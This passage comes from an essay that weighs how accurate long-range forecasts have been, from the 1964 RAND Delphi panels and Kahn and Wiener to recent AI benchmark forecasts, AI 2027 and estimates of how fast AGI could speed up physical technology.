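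The formula assumes that AI does nothing for the physical half, which is too pessimistic. Better simulations could replace some prototypes, robots could work through the night, and a rich enough programme could build several designs at once. The table shows the total for the same 15-year programme if the physical half also gets faster:

| Physical half | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
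|---|---|---|
| No faster | 8.25 years | 7.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 4.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Five times as fast | 2.25 years | 1.5 years |

Once the thinking is ten times faster, increasing that to a hundred times saves less than nine more months, while doubling the speed of the physical work saves almost four years. Even if the thinking took almost no time, building and testing would have to go roughly four to eight times as fast to finish in Cotra's year or two.

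Forethought notes that people have built very ambitious factories in less than a year when they really tried. The Manhattan Project took just under three years to produce an atomic bomb, partly because the United States built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant at once instead of waiting to see which worked best. But the project also shows how little faster design can help, because engineers had finished designing the uranium bomb by early 1945 and then had to wait until July for enough uranium.

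Some steps in developing fusion would be especially hard to speed up, such as testing whether materials can withstand years of neutron damage. A superintelligence might design a more intense neutron source for the tests, but somebody would have to build it. I would guess AI could make the physical half of a fusion programme two or three times as fast in the first few years, which would bring the total in the example to roughly three to four and a half years. That would get one plant working, but supplying a tenth of the world's energy would take thousands of plants.

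The speed of light limits how short an interstellar trip can be, however quickly the spacecraft is designed. Even if a superintelligence launched a probe at 90% of light speed on its first day, the probe would take 4.7 years to reach Proxima Centauri.

### What forecasters expect five years after AGI

Metaculus' series of forecasts about the world five years after AGI allows more time than Cotra does. The newest available readings for the physical milestones are from November 2025:

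| Five years after AGI | Forecast | Forecasters | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion supplies over a tenth of the world's energy | 20% | 66 | November 2025 |
| Somebody has uploaded a human mind | 4.5% | 85 | 2026 |
| Another spacecraft has overtaken Voyager 1 | 0.8% | 40 | November 2025 |
| A Dyson swarm is under construction | 0.3% | 46 | November 2025 |
| World energy use | 422,000 terawatt-hours | 28 | November 2025 |
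| Growth of the world economy | 7.4% a year | 35 | 2026 |

The energy figure, if yearly, is about two and a half times present use, or 0.77 on the Kardashev scale. This is close to Binder's model, in which electricity generation nearly triples in the five years after AGI. The forecasters could therefore agree with him about those five years, but they probably doubt that anything like yearly doubling would follow, since an economy growing by 7.4% a year takes almost ten years to double. Their two medians are also hard to reconcile, because five years of such growth would make the economy only 43% larger, so energy use would have to grow much faster than output. That could happen if data centres used most of the new power, but the mismatch may simply arise because different people answered the two questions.

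Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) accepts forecasts up to 100 million terawatt-hours, which is less than the roughly 170 million that a thousandfold increase would mean. In February 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a 0.4% chance of anything above 100 million. Forecasters also thought very fast growth less likely as the year went on. In February they gave a one-in-four chance of more than 1.65 million terawatt-hours, about ten times present use. By November the corresponding figure, on will_aldred's page, was 967,000, or about six times.

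The Voyager 1 question comes closest to directly testing Cotra's claim. Voyager 1 is now about one light-day from Earth, so a craft at half the speed of light would overtake it in about two days. Even a craft that left a year after AGI at a little over 200 kilometres a second, less than a thousandth of light speed, would pass it within five years of AGI. A forecast of 0.8% means that these 40 people think it very unlikely that anyone will fly even the slower craft by then. Cotra wrote about developing the technology, and a superintelligence could have a near-light-speed design, or even a working engine, before sending anything that far. But anyone who thought a near-light-speed craft would probably exist by the second year would surely give more than a 0.8% chance to one passing Voyager 1 by the fifth.

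Among the physical milestones, forecasters give fusion the best chance, at 20%. A separate Metaculus question, *When will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's primary energy?* (2022), which doesn't assume AGI, had a median of 2075 from 153 forecasters in August 2025. That is 45 years after the platform's median for the first general AI, so the typical forecaster doesn't seem to expect AGI to bring fusion power on that scale quickly.

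These forecasts deserve only modest weight. Few people made them, and most of the figures are a year old, from before METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The five-year period also starts at AGI, so superintelligence may have existed for only two or three years when the questions resolve. Still, the forecasts are far from Cotra's claim that such technologies will probably exist after a year or two. The forecasters give the space milestones less than a 1% chance within five years of AGI.

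## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

In 1964, experts predicted dates for many of the technologies that forecasters now compare with superintelligence. One panel gave controlled fusion power an even chance of arriving by 1986. Another gave the same chance to a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests by 1990. Fusion power still hasn't arrived, and the machine was about 35 years late.

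*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) collected these dates for RAND from 82 people. It is the closest historical parallel to today's forecasts because it covered machine intelligence, fusion, ageing and spaceflight together, before anyone knew which would prove hardest.

### How the RAND panels reached their dates

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which gathers a group's opinion without a meeting. Gordon explains in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that the loudest person in a meeting can prevail over someone with a better argument, and that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion in front of their peers. In a Delphi study, the participants stay anonymous. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and ask the questions again.

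The science panel went through four rounds, about two months apart:

1. Panelists listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. The organisers cut the list to 49.
2. For each invention, panelists spread their probability over a series of periods. The organisers found the year by which each person's probability reached 50%, and took the median of those years.
3. Panelists saw where the group agreed, and those who disagreed strongly gave their reasons.
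4. Panelists read the minority's reasons and gave their final dates.

Each questionnaire drew only 14 or 15 answers on average, and just over half of the participants were RAND staff or consultants. Their opinions converged, and by the last round the range of years containing the middle half of the answers had typically shrunk to about five-eighths of its original width. But people can agree on a wrong date, and some of the convergence came from changes to the questions. The median date for widely accepted drugs that alter personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 within a few months.

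Rewording also had a large effect on forecasts of machine intelligence. The automation panel was first asked about "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", which is close to what people now call superintelligence. The median answer was around 2030, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer then asked about the IQ test instead, to make the question less ambiguous, and the median fell to 1995 and then to 1990. A machine could pass an IQ test long before it became the most significant intelligence on Earth, so these were different questions, though Gordon and Helmer present them as one question whose answers became more precise. The discarded median is very close to many current forecasts, but with so few people and such scattered answers, that could easily be luck.

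### What the panels expected first

| Milestone | Median forecast in 1964 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon | Between 1968 and 1970 | 1969 |
| Permanent Moon base | 1984 or earlier | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet |
| People land on Mars | 1990 or earlier | Not yet |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | About 2025 |
| Drugs add 50 years to the human lifespan | 2020 | Not yet |
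| Crewed ship leaves for another star | Possibly by 2100 | Not yet |

The panels' lists are in order of median date, so some of these dates can be inferred from the items around them. For example, control of ageing comes between two items with medians of 2020, so its median must also be 2020. The date for the IQ machine is less certain. Language models could take such tests by the mid-2020s, but people disagree about how to score a machine whose training data may have included similar questions.

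The panels therefore expected fusion power slightly before the IQ machine, and both well before control of ageing or a starship. They weren't confident that fusion would come first, since the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000 for fusion and from 1984 to 2000 for the machine. In fact, the machine came before fusion, the Moon base and the Mars landing. Fusion is already at least a year or two behind the machine and will probably arrive a decade or more after it.

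The space panel also wrongly predicted that the first human landing on Mars would come just before the first probes left the solar system. Pioneer 10 passed the orbit of Neptune in 1983, and nobody has yet flown to Mars.

The panel was right about the Moon landing, probably because NASA already had the money and a deadline. Gordon and Helmer noticed that answers about the next 15 years of spaceflight agreed closely, and they attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable. The panelists had no such timetable for later dates. *The Futurists*, a 1960s essay in Time, called extrapolation from the past and present the basic tool of forecasting. Someone who extrapolated from NASA's budget in 1964 would have predicted that NASA would reach Mars, but Congress began cutting that budget before the first Moon landing.

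The panelists also seem to have been too confident. On average, the date by which they were 90% sure an event would happen was 1.8 times as far away as their median date. That ratio gives dates of about 2004 for fusion and 2011 for the IQ machine. If the 90% was right, each had only a one-in-ten chance of missing its date, but both missed.

### How many came true?

Gordon later listed 13 accurate forecasts from the study, including organ transplants, X-ray lasers and automated translation. His big misses were fusion power, general immunisation against disease, weather control, the Mars landing and the size of the world's population.

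All 13 successes come from the science panel's list, so the panel's record can be roughly scored. The panel dated 19 developments to 2000 or earlier, and by Gordon's count 13 of them happened. It dated another six to between 2000 and 2020, none of which happened: control of ageing, drugs that raise intelligence, chemicals that regrow limbs, ocean farms that supply a fifth of the world's food, a computer link that extends a person's intelligence, and apes or dolphins bred for menial work.

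Gordon judged his own work generously. He counted automated translation as a success, though the panel expected it in the early 1970s and useful translation software came decades later. Some of the other successes were easy to predict. The United States had approved a contraceptive pill in 1960 and surgeons had transplanted a kidney in 1954, so the panelists only had to predict that existing inventions would improve and spread. But they also had some impressive successes, such as expecting X-ray lasers in the mid-1980s. Physicists in California demonstrated one in 1984.

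RAND's own short review, Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), notes that the population forecast was about 80 years off. The panel expected 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. It also expected 5.1 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. World population was growing by about 2% a year when the panel met, and extending that trend to 2000 would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer to the actual figure than the panel's forecast.

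The science panel's median date for control of gravity was 2063, even though it may be physically impossible. About half of the panel's members therefore thought people would more likely than not control gravity within a century. Bauman writes that one panelist predicted it, which greatly understates the idea's support.

### "The Year 2000"

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a larger set of forecasts in their book *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a former RAND strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, another research organisation.

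For a 2002 paper, Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews the results. The experts judged that about 45% of the forecasts came true. The best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation, and the other two were about missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power.

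Albright reported that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to the decades-long trend of computing getting cheaper and more powerful. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasters who expect AI to arrive before fusion, but the successful forecasts were mostly about machines that store, send and process information. Similarly, the RAND automation panel was about right on electronic credit checks and searches of legal records, but decades too early on automatic translators and household robots.

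Albright counted a forecast as accurate only if the judges' marks averaged 2 or lower. The scale ran from 1 for "Bingo" to 5 for "What?", with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for "Not Yet". This rule was strict, since a forecast failed even if seven judges gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3. A majority vote would probably have given a higher score than 45%.

Even so, Kahn and Wiener look very overconfident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This wording is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser also looks at the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies a probability between 17% and 83%. Each innovation on the main list should then have had a chance above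 83%, so no more than about 17 should have failed, but Albright counted about 55 failures.

The second list included "true" artificial intelligence, practical fusion energy and a lifespan of 100 to 150 years, but Kahn and Wiener didn't say which would come first. They put interstellar travel on a third list, of far-out possibilities, agreeing with the RAND panels that it was much further away than the rest.

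### Why it is hard to learn from old forecasts

Muehlhauser works for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He searched for good evidence and found little. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons:

- Many forecasts are too vague to judge. Gordon and Helmer's summary predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a chess computer might or might not count.
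- Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, but sources disagree about where a city ends, and those Muehlhauser found gave no figure for that exact year.
- Forecasters rarely say how confident they are. Being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence and terrible for someone who claimed 90%.
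- There is usually nothing to compare the forecasts with, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extrapolation. Without a comparison, nobody can tell a good forecaster from one who picked easy questions.
- Forecasters had little reason to try hard, because most studies had no plan to check the results.
- Studies rarely show why one group did better than another. People who used a different method may also have known more or answered easier questions.
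- Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts a reader cares about today.

The RAND study avoids some of these problems because it gives medians and ranges, and readers can compare its population forecast with the trend at the time. But it did not test its panels against another method, and its organisers admitted that perhaps most of the questions were ambiguous.

Muehlhauser also quotes some forecasts that are easy to check. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide concentration in 2000 at 380 parts per million, and it was actually about 370. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was about 4% too high. A 1967 forecast put the European Economic Community's installed power at 370,000 megawatts in 2000, a hundred times the 1970 level. The figure presumably referred to nuclear power, and the six countries that belonged to the Community in 1967 had only about a quarter of that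 in 2000. The third forecast depended on governments and companies building hundreds of reactors, whereas the first two only required a steady trend to continue.

*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the 1970s, argues that even an inaccurate forecast can be useful if it helps planners separate uncertainty they could reduce from uncertainty they have to live with. That is a sensible standard for planners, but it can't be used to judge how much to trust a predicted date.

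### Are futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky takes a more hopeful view in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. To test that objection, he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were the most famous science fiction writers of their time, not because they were known for correct predictions.

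Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and graded what it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct if ambiguous ones don't count | Share correct if ambiguous ones count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
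| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first set of percentages and finds Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein bad. One of Asimov's successes was a 1964 prediction that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works. Asimov took part in the RAND study at about the same time, and his Mars prediction was far more accurate than its space panel's. Clarke, another participant, wrote in 1960 that factories might use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea before the century ended, a prediction Arb marked as wrong.

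Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher conclusion in a 2022 essay about futurists. He mostly examined people famous for their predictions, and he put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7%. He also thought Arb had graded too generously.

Much of the disagreement comes from the grading rules. Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. A writer who said only that something would happen one day could therefore get credit for a forecast about a particular period. Arb also left ambiguous predictions and near misses out of the percentage. Luu reads predictions more literally and gives less credit to those that came true only loosely or in part. Lenient grading suits Karnofsky's question, which is whether thoughtful people can say anything interesting about the distant future. Luu's approach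 is better for someone who wants to know whether a particular event will happen by a particular year.

Karnofsky's defence is that the successes were hard to foresee. Arb rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend behind it. But for Asimov and Clarke, the predictions rated 4 or 5 came true slightly more often than the rest, the opposite of what one would expect. One likely explanation is hindsight, since a grader may find a prediction prescient if they know it came true and merely odd if they know it failed. Heinlein doesn't fit this pattern, since only one of his 17 difficult predictions came true.

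Kurzweil's accuracy scores depend heavily on who grades him. He rated 86% of his own 1999 predictions about 2009 correct or essentially correct. In a 2013 project that Karnofsky describes, assessors judged about as many of the same predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false. A 2020 follow-up on Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 found that 52% were false, and that the false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu's 7% doesn't cover exactly the same predictions, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 7% and 86%.

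Karnofsky argues that forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than the writers' remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, surveyed experts and trained themselves to estimate probabilities. More effort should help somewhat, but the RAND panels also worked hard, filling in 348 questionnaires over four rounds. Even by Gordon's generous count, only 13 of the 25 developments the science panel expected by 2020 came true. That 52% is not much better than Asimov managed in casual essays. The RAND questions may have been harder, so effort may still have improved accuracy, but the benefit is hard to find in the record.

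### Does accuracy fall with distance?

The science panel's forecasts did much worse after 2000, and Kurzweil's did worse at 20 years than at 10. This is partly because people give early dates to inventions that engineers are already working on and late dates to speculative ones. Still, Fye and colleagues checked several hundred technology forecasts in 2013 and also found that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts based on quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were more accurate than those based on opinion.

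But long-range forecasts can still be accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored 20- to 30-year forecasts of military technology and found an average accuracy of 76%. Military technology is easier to predict than most, because armies plan their equipment decades ahead and then pay for it. Karnofsky cites the 76% figure alongside another study's 37%, and says both are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser also isn't convinced by the random-guessing baseline that Fye and colleagues used.

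The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run better-designed tests, though of political and economic forecasts. Muehlhauser checked Tetlock's scores and found that accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, but by less than he had expected. People often cite Tetlock's work as proof that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, but most of his ten-year and 25-year questions hadn't come due when he published those scores in 2005. In results from 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting, up to 25 years ahead, which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

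### Being right about whether and wrong about when

A forecaster can be right that something is possible and still be badly wrong about the date. Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation, one of the successes that Denain and Ho cite, showed that a rocket could reach space, but not whether that would take 40 years or 140. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2, flew as early as it did because a government at war had paid for it.

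Early in 1945, Clarke suggested that a satellite circling the Earth once a day could relay signals, "perhaps half a century ahead". The first satellite to stay above a fixed point on the equator went up in 1964, about 30 years earlier than he guessed. Also in 1964, he predicted that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth and do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, perhaps within 50 years. This time he got both the technology and the date about right.

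Experts have also been too pessimistic. The National Space Society reviewed an older book of expert-panel forecasts in which most experts thought solar power stations in orbit would never be practical, because it cost $100,000 to launch a kilogram. It now costs a few thousand dollars. Orbital power stations still don't exist, so the experts may yet be right, but they were wrong to treat the launch price as permanent.

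Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are famous because someone later built what they described. Many other sound calculations described technologies that never came into use. Nuclear explosives can dig canals and harbours, and both superpowers tested them for this, but the idea is among Kahn and Wiener's four worst forecasts because very few people wanted the radioactive contamination. Project Orion's nuclear pulse ship never flew. A fair test of such calculations would list everything that competent engineers had shown to be possible by, say, 1960, then count how much of it has been built and how long each project took.

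## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey thought AI would need about thirty years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it took less than two. People who say AI forecasts are always too optimistic are usually thinking of Simon's generation, while those who say forecasters keep underestimating AI are thinking of the last few years.

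### The optimists of the 1960s

Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced many famous predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In 1962 he guessed that such machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

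Some of the founders of AI were optimistic because they thought a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Others expected to learn how the mind works within a few years and then copy it.

Popular accounts exaggerate how wrong these forecasters were. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald"). Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but on the same page he listed jobs that he expected people to keep.

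The optimists weren't typical of the field either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly over that range, the median date was about 2014. That was too early, but by much less than Good's or Simon's dates. The largest group, which expected it after 2022, could still be right.

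Some people made good counter-arguments at the time. In 1965, a year after RAND's panel predicted a machine with a high IQ by 1990, RAND published a report in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser finds that Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components do a job together and no single part has a simple function. This is a fair description of today's neural networks. He was also right not to expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two.

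After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might come soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. The end of the boom disappointed many companies and investors, but it should not count as a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

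In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala assessed the record of AI prediction using a collection of 257 statements, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. They also found that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that recent predictions looked just like old ones that had already failed. This suggested that the forecasters knew nothing useful about when human-level AI would arrive.

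Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the finding about experts to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The collection may also overrepresent forecasts that were easy for its compilers to find. A later version has 65 forecasts. By Muehlhauser's count, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012, and the compilers had ties to both sources. Muehlhauser advises against drawing strong conclusions from the collection, which seems right, so the claim that AI is always twenty years away is about as well supported as the same claim about fusion.

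Surveys are a better record because they put the same questions to many researchers. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that it then moved to 2047 in a single year. The researchers apparently changed their minds more about AI in general than about what it would have to do, since their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average.

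The wording of the question mattered even more than the year. Researchers asked to name a year put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

### The Millennium problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the original seven. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem of that rank. When AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The forecast date therefore moved slightly later in a year when AI was getting much better at mathematics.

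Even in the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems as no closer to being solved by AI than by humans. That September, OpenAI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later with several checking programs.

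Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 possible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that regularly asks 339 experts for probabilities. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030. Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that AGI could well come by 2030, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

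The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium problems a sign that it was time to panic. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he concludes that "the wild prophecies have come true" and complains about people who choose a harder test every time AI passes the last one. His complaint is fair, at least about anyone who chose the Millennium problems as a test in advance.

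### Who has been least wrong since 2025?

One surprise could be bad luck, so it helps to look at many forecasts together. Todd checked 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record at predicting geopolitical events. He concludes that the superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too fast. The table combines some of his figures with two other sets of forecasts:

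| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
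| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. METR's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need to do them.

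The experts expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that forecasts underestimated progress on three older benchmarks too.

Something similar happened with the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, reports that experts, superforecasters and the public all expected it to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI had already reached 3 hours in April. METR added a new model while the survey was open, so some respondents probably answered without knowing about it.

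Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line, when they tend to follow an S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

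The first reason also means there is little independent evidence here, because forecasters who all doubted the same trend would be too low on every benchmark if it continued. Forecasters haven't always erred in this direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

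People who follow AI closely predicted its 2025 benchmark results well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to beat humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion.

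Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these short-term questions than those who expected it later, so accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence about whose date for superintelligence is right. Two people can agree about how AI will score on next year's tests and still disagree about whether those tests measure progress toward superintelligence.

Company leaders look less accurate in some other sources than in Todd's comparison. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the anonymous site picks "the loudest"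 predictions, which are probably wilder than most, and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18, so a leader can miss most deadlines and still be a useful guide.

### How is the AI 2027 scenario doing?

*AI 2027* was meant to be an aggressive scenario, and its many numbers make it unusually easy to check. For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. In February 2026 they estimated that progress overall had been 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. Todd puts it between 70% and 90%.

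The single figure combines predictions that varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was either on schedule or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on which curve it is compared with, because the original graph contained an error. The averaging method also matters, since counting every prediction equally, instead of first grouping them by subject, raises the February average from about 65% to 75%.

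In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If events moved at 65% of the scenario's speed, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and December 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly later on, which pushed the dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group's forecasts have since become earlier. Scaling the timeline this way assumes that the hard steps at the end will slip by the same proportion as the easy ones at the start, which nobody can check yet.

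### The 0.4% estimate

The most careful case for slow progress may be Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten things that would all have to happen, estimated the chance of each one assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

| Step | Their estimate | By December 2026 |
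|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Not yet, but much closer than in 2023 |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | In subjects where a computer can check the answers |
| Costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | Probably true for many desk tasks |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not yet |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Growing fast, but far from enough to do most human work |
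| No derailment by regulation, AI itself, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% | None so far |

The product is 0.4%. The 16% estimate for cost looks worst in hindsight. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, which they thought performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 10,000 times the mid-range figure that Sharma used. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need a similar amount, within a factor of 10,000 either way. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token (a word or part of one), so writing 100 tokens a second takes about 2 × 10^13 operations a second, far below the bottom of their range. AI that can do every job might need much more than that, but 16% now seems too low.

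If the first three steps were certain, the estimate would still be only about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from robots, factories, power stations and politics. The lack of a war or pandemic since 2023 doesn't change the estimate much, because only three and a half of the twenty years have passed and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the danger of war to rise as AGI got closer.

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low number. The method is valid if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened. But an AI that could do any desk job would also help design robots and chip factories, and they doubted this would speed up hardware progress much. Anyone who expects an industrial explosion would give the later steps far better odds.

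Their definition of transformative AGI is also very demanding. The AI has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and companies have to be using it at scale. An expensive superhuman AI in a laboratory wouldn't count, so superintelligence could arrive in 2028 without proving them wrong.

### Driverless cars and Rodney Brooks's scorecard

In 2016 several car companies said they would sell cars that drive themselves under most conditions by about 2021. Allyn-Feuer correctly predicted in print that they wouldn't, because of the huge variety of unusual situations on the road.

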